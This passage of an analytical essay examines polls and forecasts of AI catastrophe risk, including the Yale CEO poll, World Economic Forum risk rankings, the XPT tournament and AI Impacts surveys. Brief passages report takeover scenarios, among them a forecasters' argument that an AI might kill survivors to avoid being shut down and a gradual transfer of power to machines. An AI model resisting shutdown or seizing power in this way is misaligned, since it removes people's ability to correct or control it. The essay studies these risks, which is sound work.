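The number of people who could have answered is also uncertain. Chief Executive counted more than 250 leaders at the event, including people from government, academia and entertainment, while the organisers referred to 200 top CEOs. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog post that draws on the summit's summary, lists participants who were not serving chief executives, including a researcher at MIT and a former head of Time Warner. It also lists Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement. It is unclear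 whether any of them were among the 119 who answered.

Suppose for a moment that the 119 were a random sample of all chief executives. The usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 119) ≈ 0.089,

or about nine percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 51%. A majority would be just within reach, and so would a third.

But they were not a random sample. Taylor (2023) noted in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that the summit was invitation-only. Sonnenfeld chose whom to invite, the guests chose whether to attend, and those who attended chose whether to answer. The margin of error does not account for these choices. The day's theme was the reality behind the "vague threats, hopes, and hype" about AI, which may have attracted executives who were unusually worried or unusually keen. The bias could go in either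 direction, and a larger sample collected in the same way would not remove it.

The figure is unreliable even as an estimate for the people at the summit. If 200 chief executives attended and 119 answered, 81 did not. The share of attendees who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years could be anywhere from 25% (50 of 200), if none of those 81 agreed, to 66% (131 of 200), if all of them did. The possible range for chief executives in general is far wider.

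The one-day poll took place thirteen days after the extinction statement and about a month after Geoffrey Hinton warned on CNN that AI might escape human control. Nobody had asked the same kind of group the same question beforehand, so the poll cannot show whether the publicity had changed executives' views.

The published questions also did not mention any other threat, so the poll does not show how the chief executives ranked AI among extinction risks. It shows only how many of them considered AI one.

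### From "could" to "will"

CNN's headline reported the respondents' answers accurately, though "CEOs" could mean either those surveyed or all CEOs. CNN went a little further in the article's opening sentence, describing many top business leaders as "seriously worried". The reported answers don't establish that, because they include a level of worry only for the respondents who chose "never", who were not worried.

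Other outlets then used stronger verbs. In Taylor's *Fortune* headline, CEOs "fear" that AI could destroy humanity, and Dubai Eye 103.8 used the same verb in *Top CEOs fear AI could pose a threat to humanity*. Chief Executive wrote that 42% "expected it might". Gizmodo made the biggest change, turning a possibility into a prediction with *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity*. Its article repeated the prediction in the first sentence, then gave the correct breakdown, with "could", in the second paragraph. The article was also one of the few to point out that nobody knew which leaders had responded, but neither this nor the correct breakdown was in the headline.

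The coverage also changed the number. Taylor rounded 42% up to "almost half", which is generous but defensible. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) omitted the percent sign. Forty-two people would be 35% of the 119, so the Pakistani newspaper's headline understated the result by about eight executives. The line directly beneath it, "Vast majority of CEOs believe AI can destroy humanity", overstated the result by much more, since most of the executives had said the opposite.

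The Tribune article seems to be a rewrite of Al-Sibai's *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade*, published on the technology site Futurism. CNN had described the respondents only as a cross-section of business, but Al-Sibai called them a diverse cross-section of Fortune 500 companies, and the Tribune repeated this. Al-Sibai also wrote that "the remaining 83" did not think AI's potential was exaggerated, apparently a mistake for 87%. The Tribune gave the figure as 83%, which leaves 4% of the executives unaccounted for, since 13% thought the potential was exaggerated.

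Both headlines also say "this decade", but ten years from June 2023 is June 2033, which is in the next decade. Read strictly, the phrase fits only the roughly ten executives who chose five years.

Dubai Eye softened the answer of the 58% who had said "never", reporting that they thought the outcome "highly unlikely". Someone who considers extinction highly unlikely could still want governments to prepare for it, but would have no reason to if they considered it impossible.

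In the opinion piece *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential to Destroy Humanity*, Tsipursky used the figure to argue for acting now. He wrote that the summit took place "in the hallowed halls of Yale University", but it was a video call.

The organisers were unhappy with the tone of the coverage. On June 21 *Fortune*, which had run the "almost half" headline six days earlier, published *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, by Sonnenfeld and his colleague Steven Tian (2023). They complained of "paralyzing societal alarmism" and described how executives were using AI to price insurance, forecast demand and screen drug candidates. They reported that 48% of the executives expected AI's most transformative contribution to be in healthcare, and that 31% thought it could do most for their own business in customer service, but left out the 42% figure.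 That figure may not have suited an article about business uses, though Sonnenfeld had given it to CNN a week earlier and called it alarming.

### What fifty executives are evidence of

Unlike signed statements, the poll reached executives who had not volunteered an opinion and let them answer without having to defend the answer in public. That can make a large difference to what they say. Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* describes a Yale event in September 2025 where executives polled anonymously were heavily critical of Donald Trump's economic policies, while those asked directly in the discussions were cautious and often complimentary.

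The poll is decent evidence that in June 2023 the idea of AI destroying humanity was not confined to AI companies and their critics. About fifty people at a mainstream business event said it could happen within ten years. Most of the companies CNN named sell things like groceries, soft drinks and office equipment, and their leaders gain little from exaggerating the power of a technology they buy from others. The charge that warnings of doom are advertising is therefore weaker against them than against Altman or Dario Amodei.

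The poll also shows that some executives were both enthusiastic about AI and afraid of it. Since 87% said that the opportunity of AI was not overstated and 42% said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years, at least 29% must have believed both (42 + 87 − 100). This overlap counts against treating executives' investment in AI as proof that they don't take the danger seriously.

At one summit in June 2023, about 50 of the 119 executives who answered Yale's poll thought that AI could destroy humanity within ten years. The sample does not support the broader claim that four in ten CEOs think so.

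### Later surveys of chief executives

No published survey of chief executives from 2024 to 2026, by Yale or anyone else, appears to have repeated the question or asked a similar one about an AI catastrophe, so there is no public evidence of whether the 42% has risen or fallen. Yale may have an unpublished result, because its polls are informal and its events are partly off the record.

Over the next two years, Yale's published questions about AI moved from whether it might kill everyone to regulation, investment and competition with China. In June 2024, Yale polled 200 chief executives of large companies about how governments should regulate technology, according to Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation*. At the June 2025 summit, it asked whether hype had led to too much investment in AI. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *Dizzying deal delirium*,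 reported that 60% thought it had not, while 40% had significant concerns and believed a correction was imminent. In September 2025, 73% of those polled said American capitalism could compete with China in AI.

The closest thing to a ranking is a quarterly survey by the Conference Board, a business research organisation, which asks chief executives about risks to their industries. It surveyed 142 of them between February 3 and 16, 2026, according to Albany CEO's *CEO Confidence Rose Significantly in Q1* (2026). AI and new technology ranked first, named by 60%, up from third place and 53% a quarter earlier. This was the first time AI had topped the list since the Conference Board began asking about it in 2024, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026).

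Unlike the Yale poll, this survey includes other risks for comparison, among them "geopolitical risk", which roughly covers war. But it concerns threats to an industry, not to the human species. The trade site CIO Dive explained the worry about AI as a financial one, since companies may fall behind their rivals if they invest too little in it or disappoint their shareholders if they invest too much.

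CIO Dive wrote that 60% of the executives ranked AI as the leading risk. It also put geopolitical risk one point lower (59%) and cyber risk four points lower (56%), though Axios assigns those two figures to the previous quarter. The three shares add up to 175%, which is possible only if each executive could name several risks, so the 60% is the share who put AI among their top concerns. Inc. Arabia then reported that 60% of CEOs feared AI more than war. On CIO Dive's figures, between 1% and 41% named AI without also naming geopolitical risk.

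Reporters can warn readers about the limits of such polls. In April 2026, the organisers of the AI Infra Summit conference polled executives from large companies at another exclusive event and found that 75% thought AI agents either lived up to the hype or were underestimated. The Next Web noted near the top of its report that the sample was 29 people and too small to be representative. Egan, Gizmodo and Taylor all gave the number of respondents to the Yale poll, but none warned that those executives might not represent anyone else.

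In the second quarter of 2026, AI was still among the top concerns in the Conference Board's survey, although nearly two thirds of the executives now named cyber risk. Albany CEO's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2* (2026) reports that 56% expected AI to have only a moderate impact and not to fundamentally transform their industry. Most of the executives therefore cannot have meant extinction when they called AI a top risk.

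## The World Economic Forum's yearly ranking of global risks

Each January the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation that hosts the Davos meetings, publishes a ranking of global risks by severity. In its survey, leaders judge AI alongside other threats, which they did not do in the Yale poll that produced the 42% figure. *The Global Risks Report 2026* ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The same people gave both answers in the same questionnaire, so a writer can cite the report correctly and make leaders seem either calm or alarmed about AI by choosing which ranking to mention.

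### How the Forum makes the list

The Forum sends its Global Risks Perception Survey to its network of decision-makers and experts. For the 2026 edition, it received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates, blank forms and responses completed in under two minutes. Of these respondents, 38% work in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, and about 10% each in government and international organisations. More than half live in Europe or Northern America. The Forum doesn't include the number of people invited in its description of the method, so outsiders can't calculate the response rate.

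The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The definition includes harms much less severe than extinction, so it covers inflation and labour shortages as well as nuclear weapons.

Respondents score the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum ranks the risks by their unweighted average scores. For the 2026 edition, 1,105 people scored at least one risk. In a separate question, respondents pick from a list the one risk they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year.

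### AI beside war, weather, disease and misinformation

The table compares the 2026 ranks with those in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), which had 34 risks and 1,490 respondents.

| Risk | 2024 edition, two years | 2024 edition, ten years | 2026 edition, two years | 2026 edition, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 29th | 6th | 30th | 5th |
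| Armed conflict | 5th | 15th | 5th | 12th |
| Extreme weather | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 1st |
| Infectious diseases | 23rd | 19th | 27th | 22nd |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1st | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 31st | 26th | 28th | 20th |

The edition in between, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025), had similar results. It ranked AI 31st over two years and sixth over ten. Misinformation was first over two years and fifth over ten, extreme weather was second and first, and infectious diseases were 27th over two years. Respondents named armed conflict as the most likely global crisis of 2025, and AI was 13th on that list.

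AI never topped the ranking at either time horizon in these three editions. But in the ten-year rankings of 2024 and 2026, it placed well above infectious diseases and above biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the items closest to the pandemics and nuclear war named in the 2023 extinction statement. These results don't support the headline "Leaders rank AI above nuclear war", because the ranking measures severity rather than probability, and its AI item covers adverse outcomes, not just extinction.

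### Why AI is both 30th and fifth

The World Economic Forum says harm from AI may rank low among risks for the next two years because respondents see it as still fairly distant, or because they count it under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation.

Overlap between risk categories can't easily explain the 25-place gap between AI's short-term and ten-year rankings. Some respondents surely do record worries about AI under other risks. Someone who worries about deepfakes in elections, for example, can count that under misinformation and give AI a low score. But misinformation, cyber insecurity and armed conflict are on both lists, so the overlap should lower AI's rank on both.

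The time horizon explains more of AI's rise in the ranking. Biodiversity loss climbs almost as far as AI, from 26th over two years to second over ten, and critical change to Earth systems goes from 24th to third. Geoeconomic confrontation, such as tariffs and sanctions, drops from first to 19th. Respondents apparently put crises they can already see at the top of the two-year list, and problems they expect to build up, including AI and ecological decline, at the top of the ten-year list.

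The gap between AI's two-year and ten-year rankings is also easy to mistake for a trend. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) described AI as "surging" from 30th place to fifth, but both ranks came from the same survey, the first for a two-year horizon and the second for ten years. The Forum encouraged this reading by calling AI the risk with the largest rise in ranking "over time". CNBC's *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, by Brewer and Handley, left the horizon out of its headline, although AI ranked fourth from the bottom over two years.

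### What a severity score leaves out

A severity score does not tell a reader how probable the respondent thinks the harm is. The phrase "likely impact" leaves people to decide whether to allow for probability. Take a respondent who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe worth a 7 within ten years, and a 98% chance that it does harm worth only a 1. If she scores how bad the catastrophe would be, she answers 7. If she weights each outcome by its probability, she gets

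0.02 × 7 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.12,

and answers 1. The same belief can produce the highest score on the scale or the lowest. If everyone shared her belief and half of them read the question each way, the average would be 4, and it would describe nobody's view.

The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who gives extreme weather a 7 because it will certainly kill many people and cost a great deal can't rate human extinction any higher. Asteroid strikes, for example, are grouped with earthquakes and volcanoes under non-weather natural disasters, which ranked last of all 33 risks over ten years. Respondents presumably know that a large enough asteroid could kill everyone, but don't expect one.

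The respondents also scored something much broader than extinction. The Forum's definition of the AI item covers any "intended or unintended negative consequences" for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Its chapter on the subject is mostly about unemployment, a loss of purpose among people whose work machines have taken over, and mistakes by military systems. The chapter also describes a loss of control to AI as the ultimate threat to societies, and includes a scenario in which power shifts gradually from people to machines over the next decade. If that shift were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe. But an economist who expects nothing worse than mass unemployment could also give AI a 6, which would count the same as a 6 from someone who expects that catastrophe.

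Another set of answers suggests that most respondents were not thinking of the end of humanity. The Forum asked them to rate the ten-year outlook in each of five fields from "calm" to "stormy", where stormy meant that global catastrophic risks were looming. For the environment, nearly three quarters chose one of the two worst options. The Forum singled out technology as relatively hopeful, since 18% expected it to be calm or stable. That seems inconsistent with a belief that AI will probably kill everyone, though the technology category covers far more than AI.

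An average can also hide a minority who fear extinction. If 10% of respondents gave AI a 7 for that reason and the other 90% gave it a 3, the average would be 3.4, slightly below AI's actual two-year score of 3.50. The pick-list question is more sensitive to people who put one danger ahead of all others. In the 2026 edition, 4% of respondents (about 52 people) chose AI as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year, which put it in eighth place, 22 places above its rank for severity over two years. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons got 1%, as did infectious diseases. Nobody asked those 52 people what kind of crisis they had in mind, so it could have been a stock market crash, a cyberattack or something worse.

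### How a small change in score moves a risk many places

The Forum publishes average scores for several risks, which makes it possible to see how much a place in the ranking is worth. Over two years, the 2026 averages include these:

- societal polarisation, 3rd, 4.65;
- economic downturn, 11th, 4.09;
- disruptions to critical infrastructure, 22nd, 3.69;
- adverse outcomes of AI, 30th, 3.50.

If one in five of the people who scored AI had given it one point more, and all other answers had stayed the same, AI's average would have risen by 0.2 to 3.70, just above the average for critical infrastructure. AI would have moved from 30th to 22nd or higher, and a reporter could have written that fear of AI had soared. A risk in 11th place would need about 0.56 points, nearly three times as much, to climb eight places to third, because the scores near the top are further apart.

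The ten-year rank is also sensitive to small changes in scores. AI is fifth with an average of 5.28, and societal polarisation is ninth with 5.12. If one in six respondents had scored AI one point lower, it would have ranked ninth or lower.

Chance alone can move a risk a few places. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 (a reasonable guess for a seven-point scale), and all 1,105 people scored AI, the usual 95% margin of error for a random sample would be

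1.96 × 1.5 / √1,105 ≈ 0.09.

Between 22nd and 30th place, adjacent ranks are about 0.024 points apart on average, so 0.09 points equal nearly four places. AI's moves from 29th to 31st to 30th over three years are well within that range. The real uncertainty is larger because the respondents are not a random sample of leaders. The share of answers from business also fell from 48% for the 2024 edition to 38% for the 2026 edition, and the Forum does not reweight the answers.

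A risk's score and rank can move in opposite directions. Economic downturn scored 4.09 over two years and 4.31 over ten, so respondents expected it to become more severe, but it fell from 11th to 24th because most other risks' scores rose more. IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon* noted that all 33 risks in the 2025 edition scored higher over ten years than over two.

### When the list itself changes

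The World Economic Forum revised its list of risks for the 2025 edition. It made terrorism part of the armed conflict item, merged unemployment with lack of economic opportunity, and merged the concentration of technological power with the concentration of strategic resources. It also added inequality and online harms.

These changes to the list would have lowered AI's rank even if respondents' views had stayed the same. In the 2024 edition, 28 risks ranked above AI in the two-year ranking. Merging the two kinds of concentration removed one of them, but the two new items both ranked well above AI. If respondents had otherwise kept everything in the same order, AI would have slipped from 29th to 30th. It ranked 31st, which the Forum described as a slight decline. Half of that decline could therefore be due to the changes to the list.

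Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, AI rose from sixth to fifth in the ten-year ranking because natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth. The top three risks kept their places, while misinformation and AI each moved up one. AI would have risen even if its score had not changed.

### What executives say about their own countries

The Forum's Executive Opinion Survey, another recurring ranking, provides a useful check. More than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies answered it between March and June 2025. Each executive picks, from a list of 34 risks, the five most likely to pose the biggest threat to their country in the next two years. The Forum counts the picks and ranks the risks separately for each economy.

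AI ranked 30th in the perception survey over a two-year horizon, but executives' answers over the same horizon suggest that leaders don't generally see it as a remote problem. Executives ranked AI first in three countries, in the top five in 20, and fourth in South-Eastern Asia. Geoeconomic confrontation and societal polarisation, which ranked first and third in the perception survey, each made the executives' top five in only 16 countries.

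AI was among the top five risks in only 20 of the 116 economies, while lack of economic opportunity or unemployment was in the top five in 72. Still, executives ranked AI much higher among short-term risks than the Forum's experts did. Chief executives also put AI at the top of their list in the quarterly Conference Board survey in early 2026. AI ranks high even over the short term when business people choose a handful of threats to their own country or industry, but low when a mixed group of experts scores every risk to the whole world. The difference may come partly from who answers and partly from counting choices instead of averaging scores, but the published results don't separate the two.

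Neither business survey includes a question about extinction. An executive in Singapore or Jakarta who names AI as a national threat is probably thinking of jobs, fraud or competitors.

### How far the ranking follows the news

The Forum collected the answers for its 2024 edition between September 4 and October 9, 2023, three to four months after the extinction statement. Comparing AI's sixth place in that edition with earlier rankings can't show the statement's effect, because the lists used different items. In 2022 the nearest item was adverse technological advances in general, which ranked eighth over ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026).

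Other risks have visibly changed rank in response to events. The fieldwork for the 2026 edition ran from August 12 to September 22, 2025, after months of uncertainty over tariffs, and geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first in the two-year ranking. That looks like a response to evidence, because governments had imposed new trade barriers. Misinformation ranked first in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. When the 2024 edition came out, the Forum expected close to three billion people to vote over the next two years. AI stayed within two places of where it had started among short-term risks, despite three years of heavy publicity and what the Forum described as a year of mass rollout for the technology in 2024.

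The Forum publishes its ranking months after it starts collecting answers. It wrote that respondents to the 2024 edition had answered before the war in Gaza, though its collection period ran until two days after the attack of October 7. When the results came out in January, three months into the war, readers could easily have taken armed conflict's fifth place as a reaction to it. The 2026 edition came out on January 14 with answers from the previous summer, so it doesn't reflect the warnings and resignations of September 2026. If the Forum kept to its usual timetable, it was collecting answers for the 2027 edition during those weeks. Any change in AI's rank would then reflect answers from both before and after the headlines, which readers could separate only if the Forum published the scores by date.

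## Probabilities given by forecasters and AI researchers

A severity score combines how bad a danger is with how likely it is. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked about likelihood separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons and other threats would kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

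Of the participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a track record of accurate short-range predictions. The other 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on nuclear weapons, 12 on biological risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run dangers to humanity in general. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the publicity that followed cannot have influenced their ranking.

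### Stages and incentives

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the institute mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's written case. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a forecast of survival to 2100 could not be confirmed until then. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave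 a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts best got the highest scores.

The method assumes that people who can predict what other careful people will conclude are also good judges of the question itself. Some evidence supports this for short-range questions, but none does for questions about 2100. The method also rewards people for predicting the crowd's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

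The experts were an unusual group. The *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* notice invited anyone interested to apply by answering questions about their views on existential risk, and the institute chose the applicants with the most expertise. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard existential risk as a top priority. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been those who found the subject most worthwhile.

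### Where AI ranked

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, so its "extinction" would leave a few survivors. The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The AI figures come from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, the experts' nuclear figures from a companion post by the institute, and the experts' pathogen figures from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

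| Threat | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 9.05% | 20% |

Superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, about five times as likely as nuclear weapons. But they considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. A reporter could therefore use the same people's answers to write that forecasters fear AI most or that they fear nuclear war most.

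The ranking reverses because they expected a larger share of AI catastrophes than nuclear ones to end in extinction. For superforecasters, dividing the median probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives a rough share of 18% for AI catastrophes (0.38 / 2.13) and 2% for nuclear catastrophes (0.074 / 4). Participants pointed out that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody is likely to bomb Arctic settlements or isolated Pacific islands. An AI might keep going after the first disaster, for instance to stop the survivors from shutting it down. Sceptics replied that millions of people live remotely and that killing them would take an AI great effort for little gain.

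The ranking also depends on the date. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.001% from nuclear weapons and 0.0001% from AI. For extinction by 2050, they put AI higher, at 0.03%, compared with 0.01% for nuclear weapons. They evidently thought that an AI capable of killing everyone was a long way off.

In the domain experts' columns, each risk was judged by a different group. AI experts judged AI, nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons, and biorisk experts judged pathogens. AI comes first for both outcomes, which means that AI experts were more worried about AI than nuclear experts were about nuclear weapons. It doesn't show that experts ranked AI above nuclear war.

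The expert groups were also small. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions, and 13 nuclear experts answered the nuclear ones. The institute kept the questions about engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared that participants would work out dangerous methods while discussing them. It asked those questions in surveys before and after the tournament instead, and only seven biorisk experts answered the second survey. The essay *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues for giving their answers almost no weight, because they were few, still students and already worried about existential risk. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, but Williams lists doctors, policy researchers and a professor among the 14, so the essay overstates the point about students.

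Whether nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens rank second to AI depends on whose estimates one uses. Williams writes that every group considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. This is true of the superforecasters, but the biorisk experts' 1% for engineered pathogens is nearly twice the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons.

The threats from AI and pathogens also overlap. For the institute's later study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if language models gained abilities such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those chances add up to about 3% and 14%. If someone uses a chatbot to make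 a plague, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pathogens. An epidemic of 100,000 deaths is far from extinction, but the same classification problem would arise with a larger one.

### Where they would spend the money

The institute also asked participants how they would divide resources among the threats, which measures priority for action. The resources were an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, before and after the tournament, except that in the final survey superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the most of the $50 billion and AI the second most.

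Hadshar and the institute suggested that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the time, though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall. So a person can think a nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely as an AI one and still give the next $10,000 to AI.

### Why nobody was persuaded

The two groups hardly changed their estimates during months of argument, which the institute had hoped would bring them closer together. Superforecasters ended at 0.38% for extinction from AI and AI experts at 3%. Experts and superforecasters remained further apart on AI, in percentage points, than on any other threat.

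Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, wrote that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, because each group should then have learned something from the other. They found it easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be proved wrong. In support, they reported that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

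Some participants gave more ordinary explanations for the two groups' failure to converge. One said that by the time the groups met, everyone had been working for months and nobody was required to post in the forum. Another remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Most of their teammates used anonymous usernames. These accounts make the failure less informative about AI, since people who barely talk to each other are unlikely to converge on any subject.

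The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which tests how well people predict each other's views, gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This would support the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting others' views were also better at predicting the future. But superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

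The institute then tried again with 22 people whom it chose because they disagreed. According to its summary, the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because the institute chose people from the two ends of the debate, neither figure represents experts or superforecasters as a whole. Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

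### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the summer of 2025, answers were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than the other group.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
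|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own field were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that the experts were closer to the truth about extinction. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example. A typical participant in either group also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

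The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views about long-range risk, and the most accurate forecasters disagreed about whether to worry about AI. The superforecasters' records therefore give little reason to prefer their estimate of 0.38% to the estimate of 3%.

The surprises about AI do give another reason to raise the low estimates. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, arrived by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Anyone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is much more likely than it seemed in 2022 should, by the superforecasters'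 own reasoning, move from the lower figure towards the higher one. That would widen AI's lead over nuclear weapons in the superforecasters' ranking, provided their view of nuclear weapons hadn't also changed.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also asked members of the public, in two different ways, for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in tens of millions when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some very unlikely events for comparison. The second median is about a million times smaller than the first, a gap that surprised even the institute's staff, according to one of them.

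The two versions differed in both their answer format and their example events, so either could be responsible. A percentage box makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. But the rare events may have mattered more than the odds. A reader of the announcement proposed an experiment to separate the two effects, in which some people would see percentages beside rare events, such as death by lightning, and others would see odds beside common ones, such as the roll of a die.

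Other surveys show similar instability. According to *Public opinion about existential risk*, the researcher Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people an identically worded question and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. He offered eighteen answers, six of them below 1%. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest option was 1%, so respondents could not have chosen 0.00001%.

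Most people apparently have no settled number in mind for the chance of extinction from AI. They have a feeling that extinction is possible, worrying, or far-fetched, and they turn it into a number to fit the answer format. This matters for every poll that asks for a percentage. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%. Dividing that by a million gives about 1 in 7 million, but there is no good reason to believe the lower figure over the higher one, since people can easily add zeros to odds without thinking about what they mean.

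Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and answers in whole percentages, has to choose between 0% and 1%. One percent was the most common answer in Rethink Priorities' poll. The same effect may be present in the institute's public sample, whose median for extinction by nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050, and 2% by 2100. Superforecasters' estimates rose 74-fold, from 0.001% by 2030 to 0.074% by 2100.

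Rankings should survive the change of format better than the numbers do, because a format that inflates the figure for AI probably inflates the figure for nuclear war as well. They don't survive it perfectly. If the true opinions are 1 in 10,000 for one threat and 1 in 10 million for another, a respondent who rounds both up to 1% has turned a thousandfold difference into a tie. The public sample gave AI and nuclear weapons the same 2% for extinction by 2100. (A poll that makes people choose one threat from a list avoids the problem by asking for no number at all.)

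Nobody seems to have run the test on experts. The staff member thought it would affect them less, because most had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader who raised the problem agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If experts' answers fell only by a factor of 1,000, the AI experts' 3% would become 1 in 33,000. The institute's later notice, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five topics for future research.

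### The AI Impacts surveys

Newspapers more often quote a much larger survey. In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report 2,778 responses, about 15% of those who received the invitation. Different random groups of respondents got different versions of the question about extinction:

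- The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. Median: 5%.
- The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. Median: 10%.
- The chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years. Median: 5%.

Because the outcome includes disempowerment, none of these medians is an estimate of extinction alone.

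Taken literally, the first two answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Many probably chose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%. The second version also describes part of how the disaster happens, and Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests that this detail may make it seem more probable.

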